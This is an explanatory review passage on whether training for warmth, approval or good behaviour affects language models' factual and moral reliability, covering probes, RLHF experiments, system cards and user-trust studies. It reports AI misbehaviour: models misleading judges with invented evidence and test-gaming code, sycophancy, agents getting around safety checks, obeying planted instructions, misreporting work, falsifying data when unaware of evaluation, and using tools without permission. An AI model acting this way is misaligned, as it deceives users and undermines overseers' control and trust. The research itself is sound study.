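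Alternatively, subtlety may be a sign of malice in harmful advice, but more likely a sign of an honest mistake in harmless falsehoods such as wrong arithmetic. Telling people never to see a doctor is so silly that it reads like a joke. A slightly wrong dose, surrounded by convincing technical detail, is more like what a person would write if they wanted to hurt someone without getting caught.

One problem with this last explanation is that wrong answers in mathematics and science, which were among Wang and colleagues' eight fields, caused about as much misalignment as wrong answers on health. If harm were the reason, subtle errors should cause more misalignment than obvious ones in medicine but not in mathematics. The average over all eight fields can't show whether they do.

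### Probes for truth and for morality

If factual and moral answers share some machinery inside a model, training that damages one might be expected to damage the other. Linear probes, like the one behind the surviving-belief measure, are a way to look for shared machinery. A probe calculates

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is a long list of numbers that describes the model's internal activity as it processes a statement, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the probe, and the weights define a direction in the model's activity, often called a truth direction. The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

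*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2025) found that truth directions are more consistent in more capable models. The researchers trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on answers to questions. The probes did little better than chance in a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, so in the trained model they were detecting something it had learned.

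Researchers have good reasons not to treat a probe as a lie detector. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a probe's results depend on which layer of the model is examined, what kind of statement is used and whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that classified plain statements almost perfectly misclassified nearly all negated ones. Truth directions also became unreliable when checking a statement took several steps. These findings call for caution about the surviving-belief measure, which compares probe scores across very different facts.

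Moral probes have mostly been trained to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not right from wrong. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained six such probes on small models, one for each category in a well-known theory of moral psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The six directions were distinct but related. Their average similarity was 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. But a probe of this kind could succeed if the model represents that a sentence is about betrayal, even if it doesn't represent betrayal as bad.

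*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for probes that distinguish ethical theories. A probe should work on related theories and fail on unrelated ones, since one that works equally well on everything may be detecting surface cues. Disagreement between the probes should also predict inconsistent answers.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on facts also works on moral claims. It used five kinds of statement: empirical, logical, fictional, ethical and true by definition. The ethical statements came from the commonsense part of ETHICS. In each, a user describes an act, such as telling a jury the correct information, and the assistant replies that it is wrong or not wrong. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others,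 including between facts and ethics in both directions.

The same probes almost completely failed to detect flattery. The researchers added an invented user with impressive qualifications and a preferred answer to science questions from MMLU, then collected cases in which the model abandoned its own answer for the user's. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these cases, hardly better than guessing. A probe trained on facts could detect a correct moral verdict but not a false answer about physics that the model gave to please someone.

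This result makes sense if the shared signal is about knowledge, since the labels in ETHICS reflect common opinion. It would then match, inside the model, the strong correlation between ETHICS scores and general capability. It doesn't show that a model represents contested moral claims as true or false, and it is only weak evidence about how the model behaves.

Post-training seems to widen the gap between flattery and other falsehoods. Probes trained on non-ethical truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on flattery in the base versions of two Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them, so there is also a general direction. But when Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B along a general direction, its factual answers got slightly worse, while most of the more specific directions improved them slightly. They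 tested only factual questions, so their results don't show whether such a shift would change moral answers.

A direction for honesty may have more influence on values. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its honesty score on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered its internal activity towards honesty, using a direction they had found in the original model. With two versions of this method, misaligned answers fell to 24.2% and 20.8%, and the honesty score rose to 79.4% and 74.6%. The steered model scored higher on honesty than the original, but it still gave misaligned answers at least half as often as it had without steering, so dishonesty was evidently only part of what it had learned from the financial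 advice.

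## Training a model to please or to behave well: what happens to its facts

Developers try to make models helpful, polite and harmless, largely by rewarding answers that people like. Several experiments have found that this training makes models less accurate, or more convincing when they are wrong. But how much accuracy they lose depends heavily on the training data and the reward, and at least one model became much more honest with almost no loss of accuracy.

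### How human approval shapes a model

Before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The reward model, which predicts people's choices between two answers, then gives each answer a score $r$. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

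$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Developers then adjust the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)$ is that probability just after SFT. The second term keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this constraint. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

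The people who compare the answers are this procedure's only check on truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score it gets in training. Training raises the score directly. Approval tends to rise too, because the score approximates it, but correctness improves only to the extent that approval depends on it.

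Suppose a question has a true but unwelcome answer and a false but pleasant one. Raters who notice the falsehood choose the true answer, and the others choose the pleasant one. The true answer scores higher if 60% of raters notice, but if only 40% do, the false answer scores higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Even with this small difference, a model that maximized the formula completely would multiply the odds of the false answer against the true one by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which is about 3,300 when $\beta$ is 0.05. Real training stops well short of this, but it also shifts the odds toward the false answer.

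Approval is a better guide on some moral questions than on others. The labels in ETHICS record what ordinary people think, so a rater's approval is fairly good evidence that an answer matches the label. But a man who asks whether he treated his sister badly is a much less impartial judge of the reply. We might therefore expect preference training to improve knowledge of moral norms, do little for facts that raters can't check, and increase flattery.

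### A moral gain that may be a habit of saying yes

An early experiment seems to confirm part of this. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, took four small models, three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B, and trained them on about 100,000 comparisons from a public collection by Anthropic. After SFT on the preferred answers, they continued with either a reward model or DPO. These are the average changes from the original models:

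| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Wrong acts that the model fails to call wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (reward model) or 40.3% (DPO) |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Down 25% |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% |
| Leaks of private information | Up 12% |
| Toxic language | No clear change |

(The changes given as a single percentage appear to be relative to the starting value.)

The models scored higher on ethics and lower on facts. The higher ethics score doesn't establish that they became better at ethics, because all 983 acts in the test, taken from ETHICS, were morally wrong, and a model that condemned every act would get a perfect score.

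The ethics prompt asked whether an act was morally wrong and ended with "Between Yes and No, I choose". The stereotype prompt ended the same way, but there "Yes" meant agreeing with a slur. After training, the models said yes more often on both tests, rising from about 43% to 61% of the time on ethics and from less than 40% to more than 80% on stereotypes. A growing tendency to say yes would explain both changes. Li and colleagues attribute the agreement with stereotypes to sycophancy, but they treat the ethics result as a real improvement. Asking about harmless acts too, which ETHICS also contains, would have shown whether the models had become better at judging ethics or just more likely to say yes.

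The factual loss is also uncertain. The models had to repeat the correct option from a list of four or five. Li and colleagues checked that the original models nearly always followed this format, but they don't report figures for the trained ones. A model that had learned to chat might answer correctly in its own words and get no credit.

Most of the drop in truthfulness came from SFT, before either method of preference training began. Human preferences may still have contributed to that drop, because the SFT examples were the answers people had preferred.

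### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen and colleagues measured how such training affects the people who judge a model's answers. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. One reward model was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. Another was trained on the judgments of people who evaluated arguments about such passages without a time limit. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing two simple tests, because human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

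The researchers then paid 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge the results. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
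| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. Guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, so readers did barely better than chance when models were trained with the general reward model and worse than chance when they were trained with the specialized one. Readers' errors also tended to come from trusting the model too much. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the general reward model, readers' acceptance of its answer rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

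The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and their arguments were consistent but untrue. The programming model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others, and its code was harder to read.

Preference training therefore didn't reduce factual accuracy in this experiment, but it made mistakes harder to notice. Inventing evidence is also bad conduct, although it counts as lying under MASK's definition only if the model believes that what it says is false. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that was almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models. This is compatible with the models being unaware that their answers were wrong.

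Three minutes is very little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so careful readers would probably have lower error rates. But many users of chat assistants don't read carefully either. The models are also small and old, and the experiment included no moral questions.

### When flattery appears in training

Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* on three open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

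They measured several kinds of sycophancy. On mathematical and medical questions, they challenged the model with a false answer, sometimes backed by an invented expert or journal article, and counted how often it gave up a correct answer. On opinion questions, they counted how often it sided with the user's stated view. For personal advice, they averaged ELEPHANT's scores for reassurance, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. ELEPHANT also includes quarrels told from both sides, and they separately scored how often the model absolved both people.

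| Model | Kind of sycophancy | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Mathematics | 65.6% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 25.2% |
| | Medicine | 66.1% | 86.0% | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| | Opinions | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Personal advice | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Both sides of a quarrel | – | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 | Mathematics | 76.8% | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
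| | Medicine | 84.1% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| | Opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Both sides of a quarrel | – | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 | Mathematics | 54.6% | 27.6% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| | Medicine | 61.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| | Opinions | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| | Personal advice | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
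| | Both sides of a quarrel | – | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

(The table leaves out the pretrained models' verdicts on quarrels because these models gave nearly the same verdict whatever the story. For opinions, 50% is neutral.)

Sycophancy in personal advice and on opinions rose substantially between pretraining and the end of SFT. The combined rate of factual sycophancy in mathematics and medicine fell in all three models, but the fall came entirely from mathematics. On medical questions, SFT made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more likely to give up a correct answer, while OLMo 3's rate changed by less than the margin of error.

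Factual and moral sycophancy sometimes move together during training and sometimes diverge. A model that has learned to do a calculation can check a false answer, but it often has no such way to check a medical claim. This fits the earlier finding that models give way mainly when they can't settle a question themselves. The final models hardly distinguished true medical corrections from false ones, accepting 80% to 86% of the true ones and 72% to 82% of the false ones.

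SmolLM3 had an extra round of training on reasoning between pretraining and SFT. Right after that round, the model gave up 8.2% of its correct mathematical answers, its lowest rate, and sided with the user on 96.1% of opinions, its highest.

Preference training had no consistent effect on sycophancy. Sycophancy increased in four of nine comparisons (three models, each tested on the combined factual test, opinions and personal advice), by an average of 4.2 points. The biggest later rise on opinions, almost 12 points in OLMo 3, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning that normally rewards answers a program can check. OLMo 3 also became less likely to stick to its answers on mathematics in that stage, so rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will stick to them.

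The verdicts on quarrels are the weakest part of the evidence. Final Tülu 3 absolved both people in 99.7% of pairs and 99.4% of posters whom the Reddit community had blamed. It may have been giving the same verdict largely regardless of who was asking, as the pretrained models did. Li and colleagues' ethics test has the opposite problem, because a model could score perfectly by always condemning.

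Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the SFT data came from leading commercial models that had already undergone preference training. Human preferences may therefore have influenced the open models indirectly. In all three families, preferred answers also scored as more sycophantic than rejected ones on a measure of the models' internal activity. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, which may be why the earlier stage mattered more. The results are good evidence against blaming preference training alone, at least in small models, but they don't rule out human approval as a cause.

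### The dispute over warmth

People increasingly use chat assistants for comfort, and developers train some of them to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone while trying to preserve their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation.

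The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for ordinary questions. The training made the models less accurate in conversation, but only the smallest scored lower on MMLU. It did not weaken one part of their ethical behaviour, since they refused harmful requests about as often as before.

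Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) gave their *Nature* article a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the article (2026), for example, most models will say that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call the idea "an interesting response".

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object that the loss might come from the conversations themselves, since fine-tuning on rambling chats could make a model worse at short factual questions whatever the tone. They took 15,870 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on three versions of them. One version had the original answers, one had warm answers,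 and one had answers in a tone suited to each subject.

They also built a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, with answers that were either always warm or in a suitable tone. The table shows the published scores averaged across the three models. Accuracy is measured on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and honesty on MASK.

| Training data | Tone | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
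| None | – | 65.7% | 49.7% |
| ShareGPT conversations | Original | 59.3% | 46.3% |
| ShareGPT conversations | Warm | 59.8% | 54.7% |
| ShareGPT conversations | Suited to the subject | 59.9% | 70.0% |
| Examples like the test questions | Warm | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Examples like the test questions | Suited to the subject | 63.8% | 51.7% |

Training on the original conversations reduced accuracy by about six points, and making those conversations warm didn't reduce it further. Training for warmth on more suitable examples left accuracy almost unchanged. For these models, the choice of examples affected factual accuracy far more than warmth did.

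Warm training on the examples like the test questions reduced honesty in all three models, by 9 to 23 points, although their accuracy held up. That set had no version with a neutral tone throughout, so it can't show how much of the loss warmth caused. But among models trained on the ShareGPT conversations, the warm ones were more honest than those trained on the original answers, so warmth doesn't have a fixed effect on honesty either.

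Shi and colleagues have a good argument against blaming warmth for every loss, but they haven't refuted the original study. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a control, fine-tuning two models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13, and they made fewer errors than the warm models under every condition. If the conversations alone had caused the damage, the cold models should have shown similar damage.

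| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Same conversations, cold answers | Same conversations, original answers |
| Models with the control | 32 and 70 billion parameters | About 8 billion parameters |
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Effect of the control on errors | Little or none, sometimes fewer | About as many extra errors as warm training |

Both results may be right. Small models may lose accuracy more easily, especially after training on ten times as many conversations, and that loss could hide any effect of tone. The original ShareGPT answers also came from early versions of ChatGPT, so training on them may do harm that training on fresh, concise answers does not. Training a large model on each version of the answers (original, cold and warm) would help separate these explanations.

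Shi and colleagues' experiments with prompts also suggest that tone can affect factual accuracy. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. They did this without training the model, so unsuitable training data can't explain the drop. Some of it may be an artefact of scoring, because the test requires an exact match and a correct but chatty answer may fail. The model scored best with a prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones.

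Their experiments are also poorly suited to detecting an increase in flattery, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time on that test. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to factual questions, warm models didn't clearly lose more accuracy than the originals. But the users in those questions didn't suggest wrong answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues had found some of their largest effects when users did.

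### Does better behaviour have to cost accuracy?

Training a model to be more honest doesn't have to make it much less accurate about facts. After Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the suitable examples with a varied tone, its honesty score rose from 31% to 51%, while its average accuracy on the three factual tests fell by only one point. A gain in honesty this large is unlikely to be an accident of the 125 questions used, but it comes from a single training run. However, the model's rate of safe answers to risky prompts fell from 93% to 85%.

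Training a model to behave better therefore does not inevitably make it less accurate. The loss of accuracy seems to come from unsuitable training examples, or from rewarding the approval of people who can't tell whether an answer is true. Developers can choose different examples, give raters more time or reward correctness separately. Whether these measures would prevent the loss in today's largest models is untested in this research, which mostly uses small ones.

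None of these experiments clearly improved a model's moral judgment, so it is harder to say how such an improvement would affect factual accuracy. A convincing test would reward sound verdicts on both innocent and guilty people, then measure factual accuracy with and without pressure from the user. Testing only without pressure isn't enough, because most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their MMLU scores but made more mistakes in conversation.

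## Released models and the people who trust them

Most of the training experiments used small models and changed one thing at a time. Developers of commercial models change the training text, the rewards and the safety training all at once, so comparing one release with the next can show whether the two kinds of reliability improve together, but not why either changed. In 2026 they often did improve together, at least on the developers' own tests, but some models became better informed without behaving better. This is hard for users to notice. In experiments, people followed a chatbot's moral advice whichever side it took, and trusted it more when it flattered them.

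### What developers report

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card describing the model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To test factual reliability, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error.

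Many of the conduct tests concern agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. These are the failure rates in the first edition of the card:

| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a safety check that has just blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a system outside the task during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
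| Following improper instructions found on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Causing harm in office tasks, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Most of these tests leave out safeguards that ordinary users would have. In the office tasks, for example, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0% when the model had the default instructions, which tell it when to ask for approval.

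Sol also misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as Astra, for instance by reporting checks it hadn't done. Such a false report can count against both accuracy and honesty, so some of the joint improvement in facts and conduct may be a single improvement measured by both kinds of test.

Results for other releases are more mixed. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians that partly measures factual accuracy.

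The next Astra release also improved unevenly. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report, describes a large reduction in hallucinations in the ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2. But the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two professional versions were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

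Claude Sonnet 5 improved in both factual and ethical reliability. Anthropic reports markedly less hallucination and sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Claude Mythos Preview improved mainly in factual reliability, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its test results. It answered far more questions correctly than earlier Claude models, but its honesty score on MASK only matched the previous best.

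| Change of model | Facts | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | HealthBench Professional score up from 51.8 to 60.5 | More inclined to exceed what the user intended |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Substantially fewer errors | Less deception and overstepping |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors | Less deception and overstepping |
| GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 | Far fewer hallucinations (ChatGPT version) | Similar on most tests, but more omission of known obstacles (professional versions) |
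| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | Markedly fewer hallucinations | Markedly less sycophancy, a few small losses |
| Earlier Claude models to Mythos Preview | Correct answers on SimpleQA Verified up from about 46% to 70.2% | Honesty under pressure unchanged at 95.4% |

Factual and ethical reliability clearly improved together in three of the six comparisons. GPT-5.6 is the clearest exception. Mythos Preview is only weak evidence that the two diverge, because a score of 95.4% leaves little room for improvement.

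### Why these comparisons favour new models

Developers often build tests from the mistakes of earlier models. OpenAI's factual test consists of conversations in which an earlier model made mistakes, and the hacking exercise imitates an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. A new model that made as many mistakes as the old one, but different ones, would score better on such tests. This bias can make factual and ethical reliability appear to improve together, because it affects tests of both.

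The choice of questions can't explain the whole improvement. Artificial Analysis, which doesn't choose its questions this way, also found a much lower hallucination rate in Astra than in Sol. And OpenAI built the tests that involve blocked commands and access barriers after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned those tests.

The tests also change from one card to the next, so a reader who compares deception scores from successive cards may be comparing different tests. One test gives a model a task that requires a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final answer fails to mention this. In the first edition of the Astra card, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI then updated the test, and in a later edition Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%, which is nearly 50 times as often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026),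 an update from October, has a test called "Blocker Deception" where the September card had "Coding Deception".

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside group, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's values. OpenAI checked for this problem in its simulated coding work by excluding tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested. Astra still had 57% fewer serious violations than Sol, though the check would miss awareness that a model didn't write down.

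An outside test by the UK's AI Security Institute reversed the ranking. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects unrelated to the exercise and invented identities to get the code accepted. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so the gap may partly reflect Astra's greater ability. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs, down from 60 of 499.

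### The shelved model

Comparing released models leaves out those that developers decided not to release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI said the model fell short at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

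The Hungarian news site Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) traces part of the problem to OpenAI's effort to make the model persist when it met an obstacle. In tests, the model sometimes tried to use tools without permission. Persistence helps a model finish a difficult task, but a missing permission is also an obstacle to finishing it. Training for persistence alone could therefore make a model more capable but less trustworthy.

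This shows a divergence between conduct and general capability, but not between conduct and factual reliability, because no factual score for GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be public.

Bloomberg reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The model's tendency to leave out known obstacles resembles GPT-6.1's trouble describing its work, but the public results don't allow a direct comparison.

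OpenAI's decision also affects how to read the table of releases. If developers hold back models that behave badly, the released models will behave better on average than the full set they train. Factual knowledge tends to grow with each generation anyway, so knowledge and conduct will seem to improve together more reliably than they do across all trained models.

### Values in real conversations

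System cards mostly report artificial tests. In *Values in the Wild*, Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied ordinary use. They collected 700,000 anonymised conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They excluded those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve a value judgment, which left about 308,000.

A Claude model then read each conversation and named the values that Claude's answers expressed. The researchers counted as a value any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape an answer. If someone asked how to deal with an intrusive mother-in-law, for example, the answer might express respect for boundaries. The analysis produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

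The researchers also recorded how Claude responded to the values users expressed. It strongly supported them in 28.2% of conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. It resisted mostly when users wanted something unethical or harmful.

These figures are little help in judging consistency. Claude emphasised healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of disputed events, which is sensible because the questions differ. To measure consistency, the researchers would have had to reword the same question or describe the same quarrel from the other side. The figures also don't show whether strong support for a user's values was flattery or justified agreement.

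The study can't show how values relate to factual reliability either, because it excluded factual conversations and didn't check whether Claude's answers were true. A Claude model did the labelling, so it may have missed faults it shares with the model whose answers it labelled.

### Following inconsistent advice

Inconsistent moral advice matters more if people follow it. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) tested whether they do in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. They asked an early version of ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued in favour and sometimes against.

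They then showed 767 Americans one of two trolley problems, along with one of ChatGPT's answers. In one problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge. Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge case, the advice reversed the majority's judgment.

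The advice influenced participants whether they were told it came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. Yet 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without it. The answers participants said they would have given without the advice also leaned towards the advice they had read.

ChatGPT's inconsistency therefore affected people who couldn't see it. Each participant read only one answer, and chance had partly determined which side it took. Because participants never saw a second answer, the experiment doesn't show whether people would still follow ChatGPT after seeing it contradict itself.

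The same three researchers later tested whether ChatGPT's arguments explain its influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants followed advice about as readily without reasons as with them, even when the advice was attributed to a human adviser. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, improving a chatbot's reasoning would do little to make its users more discerning.

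### Rating moral advice

People also think highly of the moral advice these models write. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

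These ratings measure how good the advice seems. Fluent prose and a sympathetic tone can raise them, and a person who reads one answer can't tell whether the model would give the opposite advice tomorrow. Some participants may also have preferred advice that was less demanding than Appiah's. The result suggests that users won't reject a model's moral advice for sounding inexpert, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is as good an ethicist as Appiah.

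People are more sceptical when they think about the adviser and not just the text. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Simon Myers and Jim Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who trusted artificial advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human. But stated distrust may not protect people in practice, since Krügel and colleagues' participants followed advice they knew came from a chatbot.

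Users' trust is a poor measure of ethical reliability because flattery can increase it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

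### Does factual accuracy earn moral trust?

Someone who has found a chatbot right about tax rules and train times might reasonably be more inclined to trust what it says about a family quarrel. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of advice.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. That effect was within one domain, but in *Epistemic spillovers* (2019), Joseph Marks and colleagues found that political agreement can affect trust on an unrelated task. Participants classifying abstract shapes tended to consult people who shared their political views, even when others had been more accurate. The reverse might also hold, with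 accuracy on facts affecting whom people trust on values, but the study doesn't show that it does.

Researchers could test the idea by extending Krügel and colleagues' design. Participants would first ask a chatbot factual questions and see the correct answers afterwards. For half of them, the chatbot would get nearly everything right, and for the other half it would make obvious mistakes. Everyone would then receive moral advice, randomly for or against the same act. The influence of the advice is

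$$I=P(\text{approve}\mid\text{advice for})-P(\text{approve}\mid\text{advice against})$$

where each $P$ is the share of participants who approve of the act. Suppose that after accurate factual answers, 65% approve when the advice is in favour and 35% when it is against, so $I$ is 30 percentage points. If the shares after inaccurate answers are 55% and 45%, $I$ is only 10 points, and factual accuracy has added 20 points to the chatbot's moral influence. Randomising the direction of the advice matters because people who already agree with a piece of advice would seem to be following it.

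Another group could see the accurate chatbot give opposite moral advice in two conversations before it advised them. If its influence remained high, they would be giving more weight to its factual record than to direct evidence that its moral advice was unreliable.
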